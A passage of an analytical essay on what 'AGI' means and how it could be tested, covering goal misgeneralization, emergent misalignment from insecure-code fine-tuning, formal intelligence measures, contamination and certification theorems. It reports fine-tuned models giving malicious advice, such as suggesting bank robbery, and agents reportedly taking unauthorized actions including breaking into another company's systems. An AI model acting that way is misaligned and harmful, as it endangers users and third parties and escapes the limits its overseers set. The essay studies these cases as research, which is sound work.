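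Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the problem by putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, which made the agent go for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent could find coins anywhere in a level after training in which they appeared only in the rightmost fifth. Turning towards a coin in the middle was a decision that agent's training had never included, and it was the right one, whereas the original agent faced an equally unfamiliar choice and got it wrong. How far a decision goes beyond training does not determine whether it is a good one.

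Sometimes a system's training doesn't determine which decision is right. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to find lines or yellow things. A person given the same training would have no better grounds for choosing, but could ask what the designers wanted.

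### Insecure code and unrelated answers

The game agents were small and had a single source of reward. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger case in a large language model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when Betley's team trained the model on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The effect therefore depended on the flaws being unexplained, and not just on training with code.

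How often it happened depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect outside code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using bad advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice. The researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. Because its rewards carry much less information than written examples, the researchers suggest that the training drew on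 something the model already contained.

Their evidence is a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by extracting such a pattern before any narrow training and then testing its effects. If this account is right, the model had already learned to represent a malicious character from its pre-training text, and fine-tuning made that character more likely to appear. That would explain why the model recommended bank robbery to people short of money, even though nobody had trained it to give such advice.

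The effect is less uniform than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, then compared how they completed 240 unfinished sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, and about an armed attack after training on insecure code. But only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both training runs, and both had over 200 billion parameters. Larger models were more susceptible overall. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), however, found no clear relation between size and the effect across eight open models and 13 training datasets. Deception increased fairly consistently, but other behaviours changed by very different amounts, and some models also became less competent. Neither comparison includes enough models to settle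 whether size matters.

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect is an avoidable result of training for too long. Models that showed the effect had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint that seemed safe. However, a checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from the model trained on secure code was not statistically significant, so a small effect could already have begun.

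The remedies may also be less dependable than they look. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment with 200 harmless examples. In other experiments, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment and recovery were highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Recovery at first seemed almost immediate, but once the experimenters evened out one such property without changing the meaning of the examples, they could again move the models back and forth between misalignment and recovery.

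Most of these tests asked models for opinions or advice, so they measured descriptions of decisions more often than decisions themselves. The results are still a warning about the second clause, because if testers scored only how far a model's behaviour extended beyond its training, emergent misalignment would count in the model's favour. A model that learns to write flawed code and then gives malicious advice about money has applied a lesson from one subject to a very different one, which is what people hope a general system will do with useful lessons.

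### Persistence in a new setting

METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents from OpenAI had taken unauthorized actions during a test in July, including breaking into another company's systems.

In one sense, the agents made these decisions themselves, because they had options and a goal, and presumably no training example had shown them that particular company's systems. But the decisions may still result from training. Reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards agents for finishing, and an agent that looks for a way round each obstacle finishes more often than one that gives up. If almost every obstacle in training was a technical problem, an agent following the rule "keep going" would have received nearly the same reward as one following "keep going unless someone has forbidden it". An agent that learned the first rule would continue despite a prohibition, much as the CoinRun agent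 ran past the coin.

On this explanation, the action was new, but training had produced the disposition behind it. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders do not know what the training contained. Developers may have included many prohibitions, and the agents may have disregarded them for some other reason. An experiment could test this by varying how many training tasks include a limit that the agent must respect even if it then fails the task. If agents trained on more such tasks also respected new kinds of limit, the original agents probably disregarded prohibitions because their training included too few of these tasks.

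Either way, unauthorized action is poor evidence for the second clause. An employee who breaks into a rival's office to finish a report shows initiative, but not good judgement in an unfamiliar situation. The developers' surprise doesn't strengthen the evidence, because it depends on what they knew.

### Training for judgement

Developers increasingly try to prepare models for unforeseen cases. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, describes the values and character the company wants the model to have. It contains a few absolute prohibitions but generally favours good judgement over strict rules, on the grounds that rules fail to anticipate every situation. It also warns that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it a broader lesson than intended. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when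 this does not help the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. Something similar happened when models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

This raises an objection to the second clause. If developers train a model to make good decisions in unforeseen cases, then a good decision in such a case is something they trained it to make. The model has therefore not gone beyond its training, if "trained for" is defined only by what the objective rewards. A badly trained model would meet the clause whenever it made a mistake, but better training would leave fewer decisions that count, and a model with excellent judgement might never meet the clause.

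A hospital trains doctors partly so that they can cope with emergencies that no textbook describes. When a doctor handles one well, her training explains why, but nobody would say that her teachers had made the decision for her. Similarly, developers can train a model's general way of deciding without ever giving it the decision it later has to make. The second clause should therefore exclude decisions whose answers the training examples supplied, and include those that the model had to work out from values and methods it had learned.

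That distinction is a matter of degree, and training for judgement does not guarantee that the model learns the intended values. Developers can show it only a sample of cases, and several sets of values may fit that sample equally well, as several goals fitted the first version of CoinRun. Whether the model generalizes as intended depends heavily on the examples, as both the success with scattered coins and the failure with insecure code show.

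### Repairing the clause

The clause should require that the decisions be good, and it should be clear about novelty, permission and range. It could read, "If people let it act, the system makes good decisions across a stated range of situations for which its training examples did not supply the answer." The range matters because a self-driving car that handles one strange road closure well has not shown much generality.

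Testers should set the standard for a good decision before they see the results. Otherwise they could call any successful gamble good judgement. They should judge a decision by the information available to the system at the time, since a sensible choice can turn out badly. The maze agent, for example, had no information about whether its designers cared about colour or shape. If the training and instructions leave the goal unclear, the best decision may be to ask what the goal is.

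The original wording undervalues decisions to stop, refuse or ask for help, because "acting on decisions" suggests that a system shows its ability by going ahead. Morris and colleagues include knowing when to ask for help among the abilities that general intelligence requires. They assume that a system at their highest level of autonomy acts in line with people's intentions without constant supervision but knows when to consult them. A test of the revised clause should therefore include cases where the right decision is to stop, refuse or ask, and cases where asking would waste a user's time, so that a system cannot pass by always asking.

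The repair makes the second clause depend on values, which the first usually does not. Mathematicians with very different politics can agree that a proof is correct, but they may disagree about the program that stops trading when the market closes, because stopping could save its owner's money and leave other people unable to sell. Testers would have to say in advance whose losses count.

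## Whether the definition means anything definite

The beyond-training definition leaves several choices to whoever applies it, including whose losses count. Critics of AGI treat such gaps as a sign that the term has no definite meaning, but they make three different charges. A term is vague if it has borderline cases, as "tall" does. It is relative if applying it requires a choice that the wording leaves out, as "to the left" requires a viewpoint. It is empty if nothing could meet it, or if everything would. People can use a vague term and repair a relative one by stating the missing choice, but they would do better to drop an empty one.

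### Identical systems with different pasts

The word "untrained" causes a separate problem by making AGI depend on a system's past. Suppose a language model solves every crossword its developers give it, although they never trained it on crosswords. They then train a copy on a thousand crosswords, using one of the many reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust the parameters according to how far each attempt's reward is above or below the average. The copy solves every puzzle, so every reward equals the average and the parameters stay the same.

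The developers now have two systems that respond to every input in the same way, but only the copy has been trained on crosswords. If AGI requires success at a certain number of untrained tasks, and crosswords bring the original exactly up to that number, then the original is an AGI and the copy is not. Each task that developers add to the training can no longer count towards the number, so a company could avoid building an AGI under this definition by training its model on every task it could think of.

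Many ordinary terms depend on a thing's past. A perfect forgery is not a genuine banknote, and two pianists may play equally well although only one is self-taught. However, people call a system generally intelligent partly to predict what it could do next. Two identical systems will do the same things next, so a property that only one of them has cannot help with that prediction.

A defender of the definition can reply that "untrained" is a condition of a fair test, not part of the ability being tested. Examiners keep a chemistry exam secret because a student who had seen it could get full marks by memorizing thirty answers, but seeing it does not make the student worse at chemistry. On this view, the two crossword solvers have the same ability, and training on a task normally makes that task less useful as a test.

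The reply solves the problem of identical systems, but it changes the definition. If "untrained" describes only the test, the definition needs another way to describe the ability. The obvious candidate is success over a wide range of tasks, only some of which appeared in training. AGI would then be defined by breadth, and what a system was trained on would matter only when judging the evidence for that breadth. A model trained on every task in the range would be no less general, but testers would have no unseen kinds of task left to check it with.

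This version is open to Maudlin's objection about the look-up table, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block had already described in 1981. Legg and Hutter (2007) propose a formal measure of machine intelligence based entirely on behaviour in *Universal Intelligence*, and they accept that it would count such a machine as intelligent. They judge a system by how well it works, regardless of whether it uses a clever algorithm or an "unfeasibly gigantic look-up table".

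Under the original wording, Block's machine is not an AGI, because its makers prepared every reply. If "untrained" is only a condition of a fair test, nobody can test the machine fairly, and its behaviour suggests that it has the ability. So a defender of the definition seems to have to choose between letting a system's past decide whether it is an AGI and counting Block's machine as one.

One way to avoid both is to examine how the system works now. Legg and Hutter mention a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek that a machine should also have a compressed representation of its subject, which a look-up table lacks. Two identical systems compress a subject equally well, so their pasts don't affect the result.

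Testers can sometimes rule out a lookup table in a real system by comparing sizes. There are more than 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and storing all their products would take over 10²¹ bits. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters has only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If it correctly multiplies nearly every pair in a random sample without a calculator, it must be using a method. This rules out Block's machine, but it does not show that multiplication is a new kind of task for the model, which may have learned the method from worked examples.

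### Relative to which tasks

If AGI means success over a wide range of tasks, someone has to choose the range. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that claims of AGI that omit this choice are undefined rather than false. Instead of "A is an AGI", Majumdar writes

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

- T is the task family, the set of tasks that could come up. Each task consists of an environment and a way of scoring what happens in it.
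- μ is the task distribution, which gives the probability of each task.
- Π is the performance measure, normally the average score that A can expect on a task.
- B is the budget, which limits computing, memory, practice, time and the use of outside tools.

A must then meet nine conditions. The simplest is breadth, which requires that for a task drawn from μ,

P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the pass mark for a task and δ is the allowed failure rate. If δ is 0.05, A must pass at least 95% of tasks, with each task weighted by its probability. The other conditions cover learning a task quickly, benefiting from earlier tasks, combining skills, coping with small changes, pursuing broadly stated goals, using tools, judging its own chances of success and respecting constraints.

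Majumdar's relativity theorem states that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof uses two distributions, one containing only a task that the system does well and the other only a task that it does badly. But a distribution with only one task has no breadth. Deep Blue would meet the breadth condition if chess were the only task. The proof is also incomplete. It relies on setting convenient pass marks, but one of the nine conditions requires that experience with earlier tasks improve the system's performance, and no pass mark can make that true of a system that does not improve.

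More realistic distributions show that the conclusion is still right. Suppose a system passes 98% of office tasks and 40% of household repairs. If repairs make up 2% of the tasks, it passes about 97% overall and meets the breadth condition. If they make up a quarter, it passes 83.5% and does not meet the condition. Either mix could fairly describe the work people need done, depending on whether the tester has a company or a household in mind.

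The fragility theorem is about small changes to the distribution. If there is any task that the system fails, someone can move a share η of the probability to it from the other tasks. The system then passes at most 1 − η of the time, so it fails the breadth condition whenever η is greater than the allowed failure rate δ. If δ is 5%, the theorem applies only to shifts of more than 5%, so it does not support Majumdar's conclusion that "arbitrarily small" changes can undo a claim of AGI.

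A system near the limit can fail after a smaller shift. Suppose it passes 97% of tasks and needs to pass 95%. After the shift it passes 0.97 × (1 − η), which is below 0.95 when

η > 1 − 0.95/0.97 ≈ 2.1%

That worst case assumes all the added weight goes to a task the system fails. If the system passes half of the tasks that gain weight, the shift has to exceed about 4.3%. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only if the system passes exactly 95%.

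Another theorem in the paper, on robustness, contains a mistake. The robustness condition requires that changing a task, for example by rewording it, lowers the score by no more than a set amount, except on a small share of tasks. According to the theorem, the condition fails if there is any chance of an exception, but the last step of the proof is valid only when the allowed share is zero. If rewording lowers the score by more than the set amount on 1% of tasks and the condition allows 5%, the system still meets the condition.

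Any pass mark has this remaining fragility. A chemistry student who scores 41% when the pass mark is 40% might have failed a slightly different paper, though their score would have changed only slightly. Knowing chemistry still means something despite such borderline results. AI testers can reduce the problem by publishing the pass rate and the distribution along with the verdict.

Majumdar's framework does not fully avoid the problem of identical systems either. Majumdar says that whether a system is an AGI depends only on its behaviour, and relies on this in a later theorem about certifying AGI. But the condition about earlier tasks compares a trained system with its untrained self. If one system learned all its skills and engineers wrote the same skills into another by hand, the first could meet this condition and the second fail it, even if the two now behave identically.

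"Good at chess" is also relative. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player in history, is good only by human standards, because the best programs are far stronger. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, makes this relativity exact. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating S, the player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

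1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

Someone rated 2,800 can expect to score 99.7% against a club player rated 1,800, but only 1% against a program rated 3,600 on the same scale. These predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change them.

When a newspaper calls Carlsen good at chess, readers assume it means against human opponents under ordinary rules. The term "AGI" has no such default. One person may be thinking of office work, another of everything an eight-year-old can do, and a third of puzzles nobody has seen before. They can remove the ambiguity by saying which tasks they mean, just as chess players would say whether they meant human or computer opponents if both regularly entered the same tournaments.

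Under the original wording of the beyond-training definition, each system has to face tasks it was not trained for, so each needs its own distribution of tasks. A model trained on law would take a medical test and a model trained on medicine would take a legal one, so their scores would not be comparable. Treating "untrained" as a condition of a fair test avoids this, because testers can choose one range of tasks for every system and write new test tasks after all the systems have finished training.

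### Whether anything is general

A more radical objection is that no mind or machine is general, so stating the range does not justify the word "general". The mathematical version of this objection uses the no-free-lunch theorem, associated with a 1997 paper by David Wolpert and William Macready. According to the theorem's version for learning, all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem has the same weight.

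Suppose a rule gives 0 or 1 for each of four inputs, so there are 16 possible rules. A learner sees the answers for three inputs and has to predict the fourth. Whatever the three answers are, exactly two of the rules fit them, and those two disagree about the fourth. Averaged over all 16 rules, any learner is right half the time, which is no better than random guessing.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at those. They doubt, for instance, that one system could match specialists at both protein folding and laundry folding.

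The theorem is correct, but it gives the same weight to every problem, and nearly all possible problems have no pattern to learn. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits but fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs shorter than 90 digits, so these programs can produce fewer than one in a thousand of the strings. Failing to predict a patternless string is not a shortcoming in a learner. The resource argument is weaker when tasks have something in common, because work on one helps with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that this can happen, but point out that tasks can also interfere with each other when they compete for a network's capacity.

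Human beings are the usual example of general intelligence, but LeCun denies that they have it. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said on a podcast in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argues that people are highly specialized and seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems they can't solve. For example, he says people play chess terribly because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

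Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent. But he described human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines, after Turing's mathematical model of a computer, meaning that their design in theory lets them learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

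Musk sided with Hassabis. In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They wrote that even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Neither standard is much use for deciding which systems are general. Ten yes-or-no inputs allow 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, or about 10³⁰⁸, so no finite system can handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems. If generality requires more than that, no system is general. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. A short program could try all possible programs in order of length, giving each a limited time to run, and keep the first that fits the data. With enough time and memory, it could learn any pattern that a computer can produce fairly quickly. But nobody would call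 it intelligent, because it might take longer than the age of the universe to learn long division.

LeCun and Hassabis agree that finite systems specialize, so much of their dispute is about the word "general". But they also differ over how much it matters that people can learn chess or calculus. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but people did not evolve to do calculus or design aircraft. Either these tasks are outside that range, and people can go well beyond it, or the range is so wide that it is odd to call people specialized. The success of chess programs shows that people are far from the best possible chess players, but not that they can't learn things evolution never prepared them for, which is the kind of generality the beyond-training definition is about.

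### An exact definition that nobody can calculate

General intelligence can have an exact definition. Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions from experts and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula. With slightly simpler symbols than theirs, the score of agent A is

U(A) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) × V(A, e)

The sum includes every environment e that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(A, e) is A's expected total reward in e. K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes e, so each extra bit halves that environment's weight in the sum.

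The weights favor agents that prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Test-takers who answer 10 have chosen the simpler rule. An agent with the same preference will usually do well under the definition, because simple environments carry more weight.

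Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter compare it with a basic learning program that records which actions earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats them. This program would score higher than Deep Blue because almost every environment has some regularity it can use. The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to the formula because the weights are unequal. The formula also does not depend on how an agent was trained, so identical agents always get the same score.

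In Majumdar's terms, Legg and Hutter specify the task family, the distribution and the performance measure. They deliberately set no limit on computing because they do not think efficiency should be part of the definition of intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as unfeasible, arguing that no system with finite resources could be very good at everything computable. But the formula is a scale with no pass mark, and a system can have a definite score without being very good at everything.

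The bigger difficulty is that other weights would be just as exact. K depends on the choice of "reference machine", which is roughly the language the programs are written in. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, and they expect this number to be small for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Hutter himself later concluded with Leike, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that intelligence measured this way is "entirely subjective".

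*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. It says that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a K of 100 or less, although almost all environments have a higher K. The exact share must depend on the reference machine, but an agent would lose very little of its score by failing at any one task as complicated as running a hospital.

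*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. A preference for simple explanations may help an agent guess which environment it is in, but it does not follow that simple environments matter more. A tester who wanted to know whether a system could practise medicine would choose very different weights.

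Like Chollet's formula, this one is impossible to apply directly, because it relies on the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can approach the true value but may never reach it. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. They cite an earlier test that did this, the C-Test, in which people continue sequences such as a, d, g, j. The C-Test covers only predicting patterns, not acting, but it shows that an uncomputable definition can lead to a usable test.

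### Vagueness and proposals to drop the term

Borderline cases would remain even if everyone agreed on a range of tasks and a budget. People could still disagree about whether adding in base 9 is a new kind of task or a variation on an old one. "Fluent in French" has the same problem. Nobody can say which new word makes a learner fluent, but the phrase is useful because many people are clearly fluent and many others clearly aren't. A teacher can tell that a student is getting closer to fluency without knowing exactly where it begins.

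How much vagueness matters depends on what people use the term for. If a contract ends when a company builds an AGI, the parties need a named test, a pass mark and someone to judge the result. In a forecast, vagueness matters less when progress is fast. Suppose a loose reading of AGI requires a score of 80% on some broad test and a strict reading requires 95%. If scores rise by 15 points a year, the forecast dates for the two readings are one year apart, but at 1.5 points a year they are ten years apart.

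Majumdar calls AGI timelines "category errors" because no threshold is independent of the task distribution. A forecaster can answer this objection by stating the distribution. If several reasonable distributions give similar dates, a forecast can be informative without stating one.

A vague term also makes it easy to change the standard without noticing. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He may have learned since then that the abilities he had in mind are less general than they seemed, which would be a good reason to revise a definition. Someone who has written the standard down can tell whether new evidence has changed their mind or they have just become used to the technology.

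Some researchers would rather drop the term. LeCun says he hates it, and he prefers "advanced machine intelligence", a name Meta adopted while he worked there, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*. He thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence, but he objects to the word "general".

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), which could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they cannot. They argue that a goal for the whole field should be achievable in principle, consistent with its own wording and possible to assess, and that the usual definitions of AGI each fail in at least one of these ways. In their view, definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because they apply the word "general" to something that isn't general.

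A new name removes the inconsistency. SAI also improves on the original wording of the beyond-training definition because it depends on how well a system can learn from now on, so two identical systems would always get the same verdict. But SAI is just as vague and relative as AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues do not specify what makes a task useful. They would measure SAI by how fast a system learns, but one system may learn languages faster while another learns card games faster, so testers would again have to choose the tasks and their weights. SAI also requires a system to exceed people at anything they can do, while most definitions of AGI require it only to match people or to outperform them at most tasks.

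Laws and contracts would be clearer if their drafters named the abilities that concern them instead of using the term AGI. In ordinary discussion, people who gave up the term would probably want another short name for a machine that can take on almost any task. Many already use "superintelligence" instead, which raises the same questions about which tasks count and how much better than people a system has to be.

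## Whether it can be measured, and what forecasters measure instead

Choosing the tasks and their weights is only part of what a tester needs. To find out whether a system meets the beyond-training definition, a tester would need five things:

- a record of the training data, to show which tasks the training left out
- a stated task distribution from which to draw the test tasks
- a threshold for passing, fixed before the results come in
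- scores from people who are equally new to the tasks
- a fixed harness, so that a change of software does not look like a change in the model

A closed model is one that people can use but whose developer keeps the parameters and training data private. Testers can supply everything on the list for such a model except the record of its training data, which has to come from the developer. ARC Prize hid its games, timed people on them and ran all models on the same Standard harness, but it set no score at which a model would count as an AGI. The companies behind the leading models do not publish their training records. The Allen Institute does publish the training data for its OLMo models, which are much less capable.

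### Contamination

Without a record, testers first worry about contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. Suppose a model would get a share a of fresh questions right, a share c of the test has leaked, and the model answers every leaked question correctly. Its score is then

c + (1 − c) × a

If a fifth of the questions have leaked, a model that deserves 60% gets 68%.

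Someone who has the training data can search it for long runs of words that also occur in the test. This finds exact copies but misses translations, paraphrases and word problems with the names changed. Someone without the data has to look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on the test. One method supplies the first half of a question and checks whether the model completes it word for word. Another compares the probability the model gives to the test questions in their published order and in shuffled orders. If the model wasn't trained on the test file, the published order is no more likely than any shuffle to score highest, so it would beat all of 99 random shuffles by chance only once in 100 tests. But this method needs token probabilities, which companies often withhold, and it finds nothing if the developers shuffled the questions before training.

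Nobody knows how often these methods fail on closed models, because measuring that requires knowing which test questions were in the training data. Researchers can plant test questions in the training data of a small open model and count how many a detector finds, but the same detector may do much worse on a far larger model that has also been through reinforcement learning. Even a fairly good detector leaves some error in the score. If 200 of 1,000 questions have leaked and the detector finds 70% of them, the tester removes 140, and the model from the earlier example still scores 63% instead of 60%.

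Information about a test can also leak without any of its questions entering the training data. Hawkins mentions custom training sets aimed at a particular benchmark, coding mistakes in experiments, and repeated attempts at the same test. Repeated attempts can raise the best score through luck alone. Suppose a developer tests 50 versions of a model on the same 100 questions, and each version would get half of all such questions right. Luck typically moves each score up or down by about 5 points, so if the versions' luck is independent, the best of them will score about 61%.

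A theorem in Majumdar's paper limits this kind of error. If a developer uses n tasks to choose or adjust a system, the average gap between its score on those tasks and its score on fresh ones is at most

√(2 × I / n)

I is the information the final system carries about the n tasks, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Choosing one version out of 50 can carry at most ln 50, or 3.9 nats. The gap is therefore at most 28 points on a test of 100 questions and 2.8 points on a test of 10,000, which is a good reason to use large hidden tests and allow few attempts.

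A test can be free of contamination and still use a kind of task the model was trained on. The questions in a contract law exam written this morning cannot have leaked into the training data, but the model may have been trained on a great many similar ones.

### Construct validity

A test with no leaks can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A test lacks it if it covers too little of the property, as a spelling test does for writing ability, or if the score depends heavily on something else. ARC-AGI-3 had the second problem to some degree, because Astra's score depended greatly on whether the harness kept Astra's reasoning between moves.

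Hawkins says people want AGI to be able to do any human job but test for it with narrow tasks. In one test he proposes, which is closer to a real job, a system processes documents in a simulated office by following a manual whose rules occasionally conflict. When they do, the system should ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. In the easiest version, the instructions name the two rules likely to conflict and explain how to handle the conflict. In the hardest, they only tell the system to follow the manual, so it has to notice the conflict and decide what to do by itself. This is a fair test of the clause about decisions, provided the developers have not already trained the system in thousands of simulated offices.

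Psychologists check a test's construct validity partly by seeing whether it predicts other things it should predict. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so even a short test gives some information about a person's wider ability. The same test may give much less information about a machine because, as Chollet argued about chess, developers can build or train a system for one skill alone.

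A tester could check whether models that score higher on a benchmark also do better on kinds of task outside it. But there are few leading models, and their developers train them on similar text. Almost all their scores have also risen since 2023, which is enough to make nearly any two benchmarks correlate. The evidence would be more convincing if, among models released in the same month, those with higher benchmark scores also did better on new kinds of task.

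### The theorem that nobody can certify AGI

Majumdar argues that certifying AGI is impossible in general, however good the tests are. The theorem is that, for a fixed task distribution, performance measure and budget, no computer program can take the description of any system and always determine correctly whether that system is an AGI.

The proof relies on Rice's theorem, a result from 1953 about what programs can work out about other programs. Applied to AGI, the reasoning goes like this:

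1. Suppose a certifier exists, and let G be a system that is an AGI.
2. Take any program Q and build a new system that first runs Q, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like G.
3. If Q eventually stops, the new system behaves like G, so the certifier answers yes. If Q runs for ever, the new system never responds to anything, so the certifier answers no.
4. The certifier could therefore tell whether any program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

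The argument has a gap when it is applied to Majumdar's own definition, which includes a budget for computing and time. The proof works for systems with no time limit, which nobody could use, but the theorem covers only systems that keep within the budget. If Q takes a thousand years to stop, the combined system breaks any reasonable time limit, so the theorem does not cover it. With a fixed limit, a certifier could run the combined system until time was up and see whether it had answered. If the number of tasks were also finite, the certifier could in principle run a system on every one of them and calculate the exact result, though this would take far too long in practice.

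Even there, the theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every possible system. Programmers regularly prove that a particular program will stop, although no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Similarly, a certifier that answered "don't know" in difficult cases could still be right whenever it answered yes or no.

Majumdar concludes that plans for AI systems to improve themselves are "ill-posed" if each system must certify that its successor is an AGI. But developers release models without certifying them in this sense, and a self-improving system could do the same. It would need good evidence that the new version was better, which it could get by testing both versions on a sample of tasks.

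### What 300 tasks can show

Suppose testers draw 300 tasks at random from a stated distribution, check that the system was not trained for any of them, and find that it succeeds at all 300. If its true failure rate on such tasks were q, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a system completes all 300 test tasks, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. If it fails 3, that limit rises to about 2.6%. These limits apply only to the distribution of tasks the testers used, so a perfect record on 300 office tasks puts no limit on the system's failure rate for household repairs.

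The tasks must also be independent. If the testers choose 30 kinds of task at random and set ten examples of each, a system that can do one example of a kind can probably do the other nine. The effective sample size is then 30 instead of 300, and the upper limit on the share of kinds the system fails is 9.5%. The beyond-training definition concerns new kinds of task, so 300 questions of one new kind, such as sums in base 9, count as a single observation.

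Majumdar gives another theorem, that no finite sample can settle whether a system is an AGI for every possible task distribution. It seems to rule out this sort of evidence, but the proof compares two distributions that are easy to tell apart. One contains no task the system fails, and in the other a failed task has more than the permitted share. If the permitted share is 5% and the failed task makes up 6% of the distribution, 300 random draws would miss it less than once in 100 million attempts.

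The theorem is close to the truth only for borderline cases. With 300 tasks, nobody could reliably distinguish a failure rate of 4.9% from one of 5.1%. A larger sample would narrow the range of doubtful cases but not eliminate it.

### Scores for AGI

Executives often describe progress towards AGI as if there were a scale for measuring it. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), collects three statements that OpenAI executives made within about ten days. Altman said the company had not quite reached AGI but by the end of the year would have an internal system that he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way to AGI. Brockman then announced the AGI era.

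The most detailed public scale is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The scale divides cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each, and 100 points means AGI. It is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results.

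| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. These abilities made the newer model more useful, but they are weak evidence of whether it goes further beyond its training.

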